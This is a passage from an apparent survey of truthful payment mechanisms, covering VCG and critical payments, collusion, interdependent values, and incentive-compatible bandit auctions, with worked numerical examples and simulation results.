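The payment v − H depends on the agent's value and the other agents' reports. The agent's own report, b, affects only whether it wins. It wins if its score v − b is above H, or equivalently if b is below v − H. The agent therefore faces a fixed price that it can't see, and by reporting b it tells the principal to hire it only if that price is above b.

Let c be the agent's true cost, and compare an honest report with any other.

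1. If the price is above c, the agent profits by winning. An honest report wins, and so does any other report below the price, with exactly the same profit. A report above the price loses the job and the profit.
2. If the price is below c, winning would mean a loss. An honest report avoids the job, and so does any other report above the price. A report below the price wins the job at a loss.
3. If the price equals c, the agent's profit is zero whether it wins or not.

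An agent can never do better than by reporting its true cost c. This holds whether its rivals are honest, mistaken or lying, so the rule is dominant-strategy truthful. An honest agent also never loses money, so the participation requirement holds in every case, not just on average. Chen, Feng and Zhao fix the tie-breaking rule in advance so that agents can't influence it through their reports.

The table shows what happens in the example when one agent misreports and the other is honest.

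| Report | Scores (agent 1, agent 2) | Winner | Payment | Agent 1's profit | Agent 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.50, 0.30 | Agent 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Agent 1 reports 0.10 | 0.70, 0.30 | Agent 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Agent 1 reports 0.45 | 0.35, 0.30 | Agent 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Agent 1 reports 0.55 | 0.25, 0.30 | Agent 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Agent 2 reports 0.10 | 0.50, 0.60 | Agent 2 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
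| Agent 2 reports 0.25 | 0.50, 0.45 | Agent 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Agent 2 reports 0.60 | 0.50, 0.10 | Agent 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |

Agent 1 loses nothing by reporting 0.10 here, but it risks a loss. If agent 2's cost were 0.05, agent 1's price would be 0.15, and agent 1 would win the job by reporting 0.10 but lose 0.15 on it.

Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, made the same argument for a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. He also noted that bidders only have to work out what the item is worth to them and can stop spending money on guessing what others will bid.

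Agents don't always need to put a number on their costs. A household may not know what it costs to run the washing machine at night, but it can say which of two schedules it prefers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) estimates costs from such comparisons and bases the payments on the estimates. The most an agent can gain by answering dishonestly shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

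### Paying agents what they ask

VCG pays agent 1 more than the 0.3 it reported because agents who receive only what they ask for will ask for more than their costs. If agent 1 knew agent 2's score, it could ask for almost 0.5 and still win.

An agent usually doesn't know how strong its competition is, and a wrong guess can send the job to the wrong agent. Suppose agent 1 expects little competition and asks for 0.65, while agent 2 asks for 0.5. Their scores are 0.15 and 0.2, so agent 2 wins. The trial then creates a surplus (value minus true cost) of 0.3, instead of the 0.5 that agent 1 would have created.

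Vickrey worked out how bidders would behave if they all understood this and responded to one another as well as possible. He analysed a sale, but the same calculation applies to buying. Suppose N agents offer equally valuable trials, their costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the trial is worth at least 1. If the principal pays the winner what it asked for, an agent with cost c asks for

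c + (1 − c)/N.

With two agents, one with a cost of 0.3 asks for 0.65 and one with a cost of 0.4 asks for 0.70. The agent with the lowest cost still wins. With N agents, the average payment is 2/(N + 1), or 0.67 with two agents and 0.18 with ten, which is exactly the same as the average critical payment. A principal who pays only what agents ask for therefore saves nothing on average, because they ask for more than their costs. The critical payment varies more between purchases, with four times the variance when there are two agents.

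Second-price payments and payments equal to the winner's own bid can cost different amounts when agents are not alike. In a sale that Vickrey solved, both bidders know one bidder's value, and the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Charging the winner its own bid brings the seller a higher average price than second-price payments if the known value is above about 0.43, and a lower one below that. A principal who cares only about saving money therefore can't be sure which method is better. But second-price payments always give the item to the bidder who values it most, while charging the winner its own bid sometimes gives it to the other bidder in Vickrey's example.

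### The general form

Critical payments for a single trial are a special case of a method that also works for more complicated decisions. Vickrey proposed an early version for a public agency that buys a commodity from several suppliers. For each unit a supplier delivers, the agency pays the market price that would have resulted if that supplier had stopped at that unit. A supplier who overstates its costs sells less and loses more revenue than it saves in costs.

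Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971) considers goods that everyone shares, such as street lighting. People have an incentive to understate how much they want such a good so that others will pay for it. Clarke's scheme gives each person a fixed charge, which their own report can't change, and a variable charge that depends on how far their report moves the group's decision. Other people's reports determine the price of each step of that move.

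*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers a company whose division managers have private information. The head of the company pays each manager the expected profit of all the other divisions, minus a constant. Each manager also keeps their own division's profit, so their total equals the whole company's profit minus a constant. A false report can only make the head's decision worse for the company, and therefore for the manager.

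In the two-agent example, when agent 1 runs the trial, the principal gets 0.8 and agent 2 gets nothing, so the total payoff of everyone except agent 1 is 0.8. The total for everyone except agent 2 is 0.8 minus agent 1's cost, or 0.5. Paying each agent the others' total payoff would lead both to report their costs honestly, but the principal would pay 1.3 for a trial worth 0.8.

The principal can subtract from an agent's payment any amount that the agent's report doesn't affect. VCG subtracts the most surplus that everyone else could have had without that agent. Without agent 1, agent 2 would have run its trial for a surplus of 0.3. Without agent 2, agent 1 would have created a surplus of 0.5. The payments are therefore 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for agent 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for agent 2, the same as before. Each agent's profit equals how much its presence raises the total surplus, which is 0.2 for agent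 1 and zero for agent 2. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) gives the selling version, in which each buyer pays for the loss that its presence causes to the others.

No other payment rule can do the same job for less money. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that when the possible preferences form a convex set, as they do when an agent's cost could be any number in a range, every rule that is dominant-strategy truthful and always chooses the trial with the most surplus is a Groves scheme. The principal can change only the amount it subtracts. If it subtracted more than VCG does, agents who lost would have to pay for taking part, which would break the participation requirement.

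### What the principal keeps

The principal's gain from a trial is its value minus the payment:

v − (v − H) = H.

The principal keeps the surplus that the runner-up would have created, and the winner keeps the rest. In the example, the trial creates a surplus of 0.5, and the principal keeps 0.3 of it.

If agent 1 found a way to run the trial for 0.1, the payment would still be 0.5 and agent 1 would keep the whole saving. If agent 2's cost fell from 0.4 to 0.3, its score would rise to 0.4 and agent 1's payment would fall to 0.4, even though agent 2 still wouldn't get the job. The principal would also gain from a third agent with a score of 0.45, but not from one with a score of 0.2.

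With a single agent, H is zero and the principal keeps nothing. In the running example, where a test is worth 2, a lone contractor would receive 2 even if the work cost it only 0.1. If a second contractor reported a cost of 0.15, the payment would fall to 0.15 and the principal would keep 1.85.

The principal can also use outside knowledge about costs to limit the payment. Chen, Feng and Zhao assume that no cost is above 1, so no agent can report more, and they cap the payment at 1. The lone contractor then receives 1 and the principal keeps 1. The cap works like a posted price, and a later section compares posted prices with VCG payments.

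### Budgets and several trials at once

Chen, Feng and Zhao measure success by total surplus, so a payment is a transfer from the principal to the agent, not a loss. But a principal with a limited budget also cares how much it pays. VCG payments never exceed the trial's value when the principal buys a single trial, but they can total more than the trials are worth when it buys several.

Suppose one test is worth 0.8 and a second adds 0.4, and three contractors have costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35. The principal hires the two cheapest, for a surplus of 0.9. Each receives 0.35, the cost of the unhired contractor, and the principal keeps 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. Vickrey recommended the corresponding price for selling identical items, the highest rejected bid. If the price were the lowest accepted bid, the bidder who made it could save money by bidding less. He limited the recommendation to bidders who each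 want a single item.

Now suppose one test result is too noisy to change anyone's decision, but two together are worth 1, and there are only two contractors, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Both contractors are needed to produce the surplus of 0.7, so the principal pays each one their cost plus 0.7. The payments are 0.8 and 0.9, which total 1.7 for information worth 1.

Vickrey found a similar deficit in his scheme, in which a public agency pays suppliers more than it collects from buyers. He thought the scheme too expensive because raising taxes to cover the deficit would distort the economy. He looked for cheaper versions, but they all seemed either to need outside information about the right price or to give people a reason to misreport again.

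A principal can limit its spending if it accepts that some worthwhile trials won't happen. If it announces in advance that it will pay at most 0.45 and ignore any higher report, agent 1 receives 0.45 and makes a profit of 0.15. Agents still do best by reporting honestly, because the limit doesn't depend on anyone's report. With a limit of 0.25, however, neither trial takes place, although agent 1's would have created a surplus of 0.5.

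### Collusion and false rivals

The proof of truthfulness covers only one agent misreporting at a time, so it doesn't rule out collusion. If agent 2 reports 0.7 instead of 0.4, its score falls to zero and agent 1's payment rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The principal keeps nothing, and the two agents can share the extra 0.3.

Agent 2 gives up nothing by doing this, because it would have lost anyway. It also has no reason to break the agreement, because as long as agent 1 reports 0.3, agent 2 could win only at a price of 0.2, which is less than its cost. This kind of agreement is harder to keep when winners receive what they ask for. Agent 1 would then have to ask for a high price itself, say 0.75, and agent 2 could ask for 0.6, win, and make a profit of 0.2.

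Competition is the main protection against such agreements. If a third agent has a score of 0.29, removing agent 2 raises agent 1's payment only from 0.5 to 0.51, so the agreement is hardly worth making. Clarke made a similar point about shared goods. In his scheme, participants could gain by privately agreeing to reduce the amount they pay beyond the good's cost, but this excess shrinks as the group grows. If there are more than ten participants and each one's assigned price differs by ten percent from the price implied by the others' reports, the excess is at most 0.05% of the total cost.

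Agents can get the same result legally by merging. If agents 1 and 2 merged and had no other rival, the payment would rise to 0.8. Vickrey noticed that his scheme for suppliers gives them this reason to merge and favours large suppliers over small ones.

The principal can also cheat, for example by inventing a rival with a score of 0.49 and paying agent 1 only 0.31. For sales, Vickrey's remedy is to have a trustworthy third party collect all the bids, release them together, and then show the winner the bid that set the price. The principal must also fix the values before it sees any reports. If it could lower its valuation of agent 1's trial from 0.8 to 0.65 afterwards, it would pay 0.35 instead of 0.5, and agents who expected this would no longer report honestly.

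### When agents know something about the option's value

An agent may know more than its own cost. A scientist who proposes a risky project may know better than the funding agency whether it will work. Economists call values interdependent when one party's private information affects what an outcome is worth to another.

Suppose agent 1's trial is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 0.5 to the principal, and only agent 1 knows which. Agent 1's cost is still 0.3, and agent 2's score is still 0.3. If the trial is worth 0.5, agent 1's true score is 0.2 and agent 2 should get the job. But if the principal asks agent 1 for the value and uses the answer in the VCG formula, agent 1 will always say 0.8. It then receives 0.5 and profits by 0.2, even when the trial is worth only 0.5 to the principal. If the principal instead uses the average value of 0.65 without asking, agent 1 always wins, even when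 agent 2 would create more surplus.

Adjusting the payments doesn't solve the problem, because agent 1's profit is its payment minus its cost, whatever the trial is worth to the principal. An agent with a bad option therefore finds any combination of payment and chance of winning just as attractive as an agent with a good option does. The principal could separate the two only by leaving both indifferent between the combinations it offers, which requires knowing their costs.

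Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved this in general in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*. If an agent has information that matters for others' payoffs and for the best choice, but doesn't directly affect the agent's own payoff, no scheme can both give agents a reason to be honest and always lead to the best choice. This holds even if honesty only has to be best on average when everyone else is honest, and even if the principal has unlimited money. The proof assumes that agents' private information is statistically independent and that payments depend only on their reports.

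The problem is easier when a single private number determines both an agent's cost and its value. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that an efficient scheme exists in this case if any change in the number that makes an outcome better for the agent, compared with the alternatives, also makes it better for everyone together. Suppose contractors who spend more do more useful tests, so that a test is worth 0.6 plus half of its cost. A contractor with a cost of 0.3 has a value of 0.75 and a score, value minus cost, of 0.45. Against a rival with a score of 0.3, it could report any cost below 0.6 and still win.

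Under the ordinary formula, value minus the rival's score, the principal would pay 0.45 for a report of 0.3 and almost 0.6 for a report just below 0.6, so the contractor would exaggerate its cost. If the principal instead pays 0.6 for any winning report, the contractor again does best by reporting honestly, but the principal keeps only 0.15, half of the runner-up's surplus.

The condition fails if value rises faster than cost. Suppose a careful test costs 0.3 and is worth 0.8, while a careless one costs 0.1 and is worth 0.3. The principal would rather buy the careful test, but any payment that covers the cost of the careful test gives a careless contractor a larger profit than a careful one.

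McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems*, cite their earlier result that small changes to VCG payments restore honest reporting when agents are "informationally small". Roughly, this means that each agent's information adds very little to what the others have reported.

### Paying after the result

Another solution is to delay payment until the agents have observed their own payoffs from the principal's decision. Mezzetti (2004) showed in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* that an efficient scheme exists with this timing.

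For a single trial that both sides can observe, the principal can choose a winner from the reported values and costs, and later pay the actual value minus the best rival's score. Agent 1 then expects a profit of

(true value − 0.3) − true cost,

which is its true score minus its rival's. It wants to win exactly when its trial creates more surplus than agent 2's. If the trial is worth 0.8, it expects a profit of 0.2. If the trial is worth 0.5, it would lose 0.1 by winning, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

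This puts all the risk on the agent. Suppose a value of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a result worth 1 and a 20% chance of a result worth nothing. Agent 1 receives 0.7 after a success and has to pay the principal 0.3 after a failure, while the principal keeps 0.3 either way. A failure costs agent 1 a total of 0.6, so an agent who dislikes risk or has no savings might refuse. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) describes a related problem in an example with one buyer and one seller. A version of Mezzetti's scheme is efficient there and makes honesty an equilibrium, but it never guarantees that both sides want to trade.

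Sometimes the party running the scheme can keep much more than the runner-up's surplus. In a follow-up paper, Mezzetti (2009) gave conditions under which a seller with no private information can use reports made before and after the sale to take all or nearly all of the surplus from the buyers.

When a trial is valuable mostly for the information it produces, the principal and the agent also have to agree beforehand on what each possible result is worth. A failure can be useful if it saves later agents from a bad option. If only the principal sees the result, it can save money by reporting a less valuable one, and an agent who expects this will ask for payment in advance.

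## Truthful payments while the value of each option is still being learned

To calculate critical payments, the principal has to know what each trial is worth, but while it is still learning it has only estimates. It improves these estimates by hiring agents, and the agents' reports determine who gets hired. An agent can therefore use its report to change the evidence later used to set its pay.

### How a report changes the evidence

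Suppose the principal buys one trial in each of two rounds. Agent 1 tests a familiar option that is always worth 0.5 to the principal, at a cost of 0.1. Agent 2 tests a new option at a cost of 0.11. The new option either succeeds or fails, and the principal starts with the one-success, one-failure belief about it. Each agent reports its cost once, at the start. In each round, the principal uses its current estimates to hire the agent with the higher score and set the critical payment.

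If both agents are honest, their scores are 0.40 and 0.39. Agent 1 wins both rounds, receives 0.11 each time and makes a total profit of 0.02.

If agent 1 reports 0.12 instead, its score falls to 0.38 and agent 2 wins the first round. Agent 2's trial fails half the time. When it does, the new option's estimated value drops to 1/3 and agent 2's score to 0.22, so agent 1 wins the second round, receives 0.28 and makes a profit of 0.18. Agent 1's expected profit from lying is therefore 0.09, more than four times what it earns by being honest.

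Within a single round, the winner's report doesn't affect its payment, just as in the static case. The lie works because the report in round one determined which option the principal learned about. To remove the incentive to lie, the principal would have to set each agent's payment for all the rounds together, which requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had reported something else.

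### Payments that depend on unseen results

Most of the theory on this problem is about online advertising. The agents are advertisers, and each knows privately what a click is worth to it. In each round the principal shows one ad and sees whether the user clicks. The principal doesn't know the click rates at the start, so it learns about an ad by showing it. Each agent bids once, and the principal charges everyone after the last round. Here the agents pay the principal, but the incentives work the same way as when the principal pays the agents.

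Suppose for a moment that the principal could see which ads users would have clicked in every round, including ads it never showed. A theorem by Myerson, which Archer and Tardos later generalised, then gives the only payments that make honesty a dominant strategy. Let C(x) be the number of clicks an agent would get by bidding x, given everyone else's bids. C must never fall as x rises, and an agent who bids b must pay

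b·C(b) − ∫₀ᵇ C(x) dx,

if agents who value clicks at zero are to pay nothing. The formula charges the agent, for each click, the lowest bid that would have won it. For example, suppose an agent bids 1 and gets 10 clicks. It would have got 4 clicks with any bid between 0.3 and 0.6, and none with a bid below 0.3. It pays 0.3 for each of 4 clicks and 0.6 for each of the other 6, a total of 4.8.

To charge 4.8, the principal has to know that a bid of 0.5 would have brought 4 clicks. But with that bid, the principal would have shown a rival's ad in some early rounds, and the rival's clicks would have changed the principal's estimates and its later choices. The principal never showed the rival's ad in those rounds, so it can't know how many clicks the agent would have got at that bid.

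Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, worked out which rules avoid this problem. They require honesty to be best for every possible sequence of clicks, so that no agent ever regrets having been honest, whatever it believed about the click rates. Their main theorem covers two agents and a principal whose choices involve no randomness and don't depend on the currency of the bids. Leaving aside rules that turn on exact ties, truthful payments exist if and only if the rule meets two conditions:

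1. An agent who raises its bid keeps every round it already had.
2. If the result of a round can affect any later choice, the principal's choice in that round doesn't depend on the bids.

The proof of condition 2 compares two possible worlds, one in which a user would click agent 2's ad in round 5 and one in which the user wouldn't. Suppose that click would decide whether agent 1 gets round 9, and that agent 1 could take round 5 by bidding more. If agent 1 does bid more, the principal shows agent 1's ad in round 5 and never learns whether the user would have clicked agent 2's. But agent 1's payment depends on what it would have got with the lower bid, which depends on that click. The correct payment therefore differs between the two worlds. The principal sees the same thing in both, so it must charge the same amount, and that amount is wrong in at least one of them.

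Exploration therefore has to be separate from exploitation. The principal can't both give a round to the highest bidder and learn from its result. Ordinary bandit algorithms are efficient because they learn from every round, which the theorem rules out.

### The cost of separating exploration

Suppose the principal sets aside M rounds for exploration. If two ads have the same click rate and one advertiser bids half as much as the other, every exploration round that shows the low bidder's ad loses some value, so exploration costs an amount proportional to M. After M rounds, the principal can tell two click rates apart only if they differ by more than about 1/√M. If they differ by about that much, it will often choose the wrong ad for all the remaining rounds and lose about 1/√M each time. Ignoring constants, total regret over T rounds is

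M + T/√M,

which is smallest when M is about T^(2/3). Regret is then also about T^(2/3), compared with about √T for ordinary bandit algorithms. With a million rounds, these are 10,000 and 1,000.

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins prove that with n agents, no rule that separates exploration in this way can have worst-case regret below the order of n^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With two agents, every deterministic truthful rule that meets the theorem's technical conditions has to separate exploration, so the bound applies to it. With three or more, truthfulness requires only that if a round's result affects which later rounds an agent gets, that agent could not have won the earlier round by bidding more. They extend the bound to this case by also assuming that a change in one agent's bid never moves a round between two other agents. Whether the bound holds without this assumption was still open when they wrote.

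The loss is also large on easy problems. When one ad is clearly better than the rest, a good bandit algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically in T. A rule with separate exploration and worst-case regret of about T^(2/3) must incur nearly that much regret on these problems too, because its exploration is set in advance for the hard cases and can't stop early when the bids make the best ad obvious.

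A simple auction comes close to the bound. The principal first shows each ad equally often for a fixed number of rounds and charges nothing. It then multiplies each agent's clicks from those rounds by the agent's bid and gives all the remaining rounds to the agent with the highest product. If two agents had 50 and 40 clicks and bid 1 and 0.9, the products are 50 and 36. The first agent wins and pays 36/50 = 0.72 per click, the lowest bid that would still have won. Bids don't affect the click counts, so the usual second-price argument for truthful bidding applies.

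Revenue losses follow the same pattern. Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, compared the principal's revenue with that of a second-price auction run by someone who knows the click rates. They found that the shortfall must be of order T^(2/3). They call the extra factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 for a million rounds, the price of truthfulness. The bound holds even if the principal can wait until the end to set payments, and even if truthful bidding is not the best strategy for a small fraction of click sequences.

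Devanur and Kakade also show that the free rounds are unavoidable. If a round goes to the same agent whatever the bids, the lowest bid that would have won it is zero, so the principal can't charge for it. Advertisers might bid only during the free rounds, so they suggest choosing those rounds at random. They also note that, contrary to its inventors' belief, an auction published by Gonen and Pavlov in 2007 is not truthful, because the payments it needs depend on clicks that the principal never sees.

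### Randomly lowering bids

The lower bound applies to principals that make no random choices, and to those that pick at random among rules that are each truthful. A principal can avoid it by requiring only that honesty be best on average over its own random draws. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) shows how to do this without working out the payment formula.

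The formula has two parts. The principal can observe b·C(b), the agent's bid times its clicks. The other part, the integral, equals b times the average number of clicks the agent would get if its bid were a random number between 0 and b. The principal can't calculate that average, but it can sometimes run the experiment. Let μ be a small probability. The principal then does the following:

1. It leaves each agent's bid unchanged with probability 1 − μ. Otherwise, it multiplies the bid by a random number between 0 and 1.
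2. It runs the bandit algorithm once, using the changed bids.
3. It charges each agent its original bid for every click it gets. If it lowered the agent's bid, it also pays a rebate of 1/μ times that charge.

The principal pays the rebate only with probability μ, so the rebate is 1/μ times the quantity it estimates. Lowering bids changes the rule that agents face, and the rebate has to match the changed rule. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins make it match by generating the random number as a uniform draw raised to the power 1/(1 − μ).

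Suppose μ is 0.01 and the agent should pay 4.8. In 99 cases out of 100, it pays its full bid for each of its 10 clicks, for a total of 10. In the remaining case, the principal lowers the agent's bid, and the agent gets about 5 clicks on average and receives about 510, net of the charge for those clicks. Its average payment is therefore about 4.8. An honest agent never pays more than its clicks are worth, whatever the random draws.

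This method works with any rule under which a higher bid never gets fewer clicks. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which picks the option with the highest average plus a bonus that shrinks with each trial, meets this condition on average over the randomness in users' clicks. Suppose each ad has a stack of cards, with the kth card showing whether a user clicks the kth time the ad appears. For any fixed stacks, if an agent raises its bid, its ad will have appeared at least as many times by any round, and so will have received at least as many clicks.

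The condition can fail if the list of results is fixed for each round instead of each turn. Suppose there are two rounds, and users would click neither ad in the first and whichever ad they see in the second. An agent can then gain by bidding low, so that its rival gets the first round and it gets the second. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins designed another rule to make honesty best for every sequence of clicks. The agents take turns, and the principal learns about each agent only from that agent's own turns. It drops an agent once the highest plausible value of its ad falls below the lowest plausible value of another's, and it ignores the results of the turns that a dropped agent gives up.

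Either rule has regret of order √(nT·log T), which is almost the best possible when there is no incentive problem. The new rule is deterministic and has low regret, so deterministic auctions are limited by missing information about clicks, not by difficulty in making choices respond properly to bids.

The drawback is that the rebates can be very large. Lowering bids reduces total value by at most μnT when bids are at most 1, so Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins set μ to 1/T to make this loss negligible. With a million rounds, an agent with 500,000 clicks worth one cent each would then pay $5,000 almost every time and have a one-in-a-million chance of a rebate of up to $5 billion. Setting μ to 1/√T reduces the largest rebate to $5 million. The added loss is then at most n√T, which leaves regret of the same order in T.

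An agent who ignores very small chances would see this as an auction in which it pays what it bids, and would bid less than its value. The principal also has to be able to pay the rebate. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins acknowledge that its revenue could be negative in a run with a rebate, and suggest running many independent auctions to spread the risk. Wilkens and Sivan later proved that no method of this kind can have less variable payments in the worst case for the same loss of value. In a version for contractors who report costs, the principal occasionally raises a reported cost instead of lowering a bid.

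### Exploring at flat pay, then committing

Chen, Feng and Zhao return to the case where the principal buys trials from agents with private costs. They also let the value of each agent's trial depend on a context that the principal sees before choosing, such as the weather or the load on an electricity grid. There are n agents, g contexts and T rounds, and costs and values lie between 0 and 1. Each agent reports its cost once, at the start, and can't influence which contexts occur. Regret is the surplus lost compared with a principal who knows every value and cost.

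Their explore-then-commit auction has two phases:

1. For M rounds, the principal chooses agents by a rule that ignores their reports, for example at random, and pays whoever it chooses 1, the highest possible cost.
2. The principal then fixes its estimates for good. In each later round, it hires the agent with the highest estimated value minus reported cost, if this is above zero, and pays the critical payment calculated from the same estimates.

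An agent's report can't affect who explores, what explorers earn or what the principal learns. Once the estimates are fixed, each later round is an ordinary auction with critical payments. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, and no honest agent loses money in any round.

If the exploration covers every agent in every context, each pair of agent and context gets about M/(ng) trials. Estimates are then off by about √(ng/M), and the principal loses at most twice this error in each later round. Apart from logarithms, regret is at most of order

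M + T·√(ng/M),

which is about (ng)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) when M is also of this size. With three agents, three contexts and a million rounds, the principal explores for about 20,800 rounds, or 2% of the total.

Once the principal commits to its estimates, any errors in them persist. In the static example, agent 1's trial is worth 0.8 and costs 0.3, while agent 2's is worth 0.7 and costs 0.4. Suppose that after exploring, the principal estimates the values at 0.7 and 0.85. The estimated scores, value minus cost, are then 0.40 and 0.45, so the principal hires agent 2 in every remaining round and pays it 0.45. The true scores are 0.5 and 0.3, so the principal's choice loses 0.2 of surplus each round. But neither agent can gain by lying, because the principal uses the same wrong estimates to choose the winner and to set the payment.

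### Freezing only the payments

The other auction that Chen, Feng and Zhao propose, frozen-payment UCB, lets the principal correct such mistakes. It starts with a shorter exploration phase of about √(ngT) rounds, again at a flat pay of 1. The principal then uses its estimates to fix a payment for each agent in each context, and never changes these payments. It keeps improving a separate set of estimates, which it uses only to choose whom to hire. In each round, it gives every agent the score

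average value so far + √(C·log(2Tng)/k) − reported cost,

where k is the number of times it has tried that agent in that context and C is a constant. It hires the agent with the highest score, or nobody if no score is above zero.

Exploration now adds only about √(ngT) regret, and the UCB rule adds the same order apart from logarithms, so total regret with honest agents is of order √(ngT). In the example with three agents and three contexts, the principal explores for only 3,000 rounds.

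However, honest reporting is no longer exactly optimal. With the same wrong estimates as before, agent 1's frozen payment is 0.25 and agent 2's is 0.45. The UCB rule gradually identifies agent 1 as better and selects it in most rounds, but agent 1's cost is 0.3, so it loses 0.05 each time. It would do better to report a cost above 0.5 so that the principal stops hiring it. Agent 2 makes 0.05 each time it is hired, so it would rather report a cost below 0.2 and be hired more often.

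The gain from lying is bounded. Suppose no frozen payment is off by more than η. Compared with an auction run by a principal who knows every value, a lying agent can be better off by at most η per round, and an honest agent can be worse off by at most η per round, plus at most 1 for each round in which the UCB rule makes the wrong choice. Over T rounds, an agent therefore gains at most 2ηT plus the expected number of wrong choices by lying. The payments are estimated from M rounds of exploration, so η is about √(ng/M).

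To limit the wrong choices, Chen, Feng and Zhao need a margin condition. When the agent in question is honest, the best choice in every context, which may be to hire nobody, must beat the next best by at least ρ. The UCB rule can then pick a wrong agent only while that agent's bonus is at least ρ/2. The bonus falls with every trial, so this happens at most about log(T)/ρ² times for each agent in each context. An agent's total gain from lying is then at most of order

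ng/ρ² + T·√(ng/M),

again apart from logarithms. For fixed n and g, this is about T^(3/4) if M is about √T and ρ is at least about T^(−3/8). Per round, the possible gain shrinks as T^(−1/4). This is about 0.03 for a million rounds, though constants and logarithms could make it considerably larger. The margin condition fails if two agents are almost equally good in some context. Chen, Feng and Zhao show that this is unlikely when values and costs vary smoothly at random, but it becomes more likely as the number of agents and contexts grows.

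Frozen payments can't do much better than this. Chen, Feng and Zhao prove that for any auction that sets its payments from M rounds of exploration that ignore reports, the possible gain from lying plus a constant times regret is at least of order

M + (T − M)/√M.

The proof uses a single agent whose trial has an unknown value. After M results, the frozen payment is typically off by about 1/√M. The proof compares two possible costs for the agent, one slightly below the true value and one slightly above. An efficient principal always hires the agent at the lower cost and never at the higher. If the frozen payment is above both costs, the high-cost agent gains by reporting the lower cost. If the payment is below both, the low-cost agent gains by reporting the higher cost and avoiding the work. The principal can remove these incentives to misreport only by hiring the agent about equally often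 at either cost, which loses surplus.

The expression is smallest when M is about T^(2/3), the length of exploration in explore-then-commit. A principal who wants regret of about √T can explore for only about √T rounds, so some agent can gain about T^(3/4) by lying. Lengthening the exploration phase of frozen-payment UCB to T^(2/3) reduces this gain but raises regret to the same order as in explore-then-commit, which is exactly truthful. Freezing only the payments is therefore worthwhile mainly when the exploration phase is short and the principal can tolerate some misreporting.

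Chen, Feng and Zhao simulated both auctions with three agents and three contexts. They also searched by computer for profitable misreports under frozen-payment UCB, trying reports in steps of 0.1 and assuming the agents knew how each run would turn out. The table shows average regret.

| Rounds | Frozen-payment UCB, honest agents | Frozen-payment UCB, after the search for misreports | Explore-then-commit, honest agents |
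|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370 | 805 | 712 |
| 100,000 | 412 | 651 | 1,123 |
| 200,000 | 451 | 455 | 1,786 |
| 1,000,000 | 528 | 531 | 5,235 |

Misreporting more than doubled average regret in the shortest runs, though the results varied widely and the average of 805 has a standard error of 324. From 200,000 rounds on, misreporting made almost no difference. The example was easy, however, because the best agent leads by at least 0.25 in every context and the simulation replaced each random result with its average after the exploration phase. Choosing an agent at random loses about 0.25 a round, so the 20,800 rounds of exploration account for nearly all of explore-then-commit's regret of 5,235 in the longest runs. A shorter exploration phase would have been enough here, but a principal who doesn't know the margins in advance can't rely on that.

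Besides electricity markets, the model of Chen, Feng and Zhao fits a platform that buys computing power or answers from competing providers of language models. The providers' costs are private, and the quality of their answers depends on the task. Patra, Damle and colleagues (2026) had already designed an auction for choosing among such providers and presented it as truthful. Chen, Feng and Zhao identify two steps in the proof that need more justification. The first assumes that the estimates of quality are independent of the bids, but the auction explores only among a set of active providers that it selects partly by their bids. The second assumes that a provider's bid has an orderly effect on who is in that set, but a provider that lowers its cost can push others out. The auction may still be approximately truthful. The gap comes from the same problem as in the two-round example, where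 bids determine what the principal learns.

### Agents who learn their own values

So far each agent has known its own cost or value from the start, and only the principal has been learning. Often the agent is learning too. An advertiser, for example, finds out over time how many clicks lead to purchases on its website, and the principal can't see those purchases. The principal then needs new reports as the agent learns, and the agent can lie in each one.

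Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) solved this problem in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* for a principal who shares a correct prior with the agents. In each round, agents report what they have learned, and the principal makes the choice that maximises expected discounted surplus, including the value of information. Let W be this maximum for the whole group, and let W₋ᵢ be the maximum if agent i were absent from now on. Agent i's marginal contribution is Mᵢ = W − W₋ᵢ. Its flow marginal contribution is the part of this that belongs to the present round,

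Mᵢ(now) − γ·E[Mᵢ(next round)].

In each round, the principal sets the payment so that the agent's value from that round minus the payment equals its flow marginal contribution. The agent's expected discounted profit over all rounds therefore equals its total marginal contribution, as with static VCG payments.

Suppose the principal auctions the use of one machine each round, with γ = 0.9. Agent A gains 0.5 each time it uses the machine. Agent B has a 0.4 chance of gaining 1 every time, and otherwise always gains nothing. B will learn which is true after using the machine once. This is the running example with the options turned into bidders, so W is 6.7. The machine would be worth 5 without B and 4 without A.

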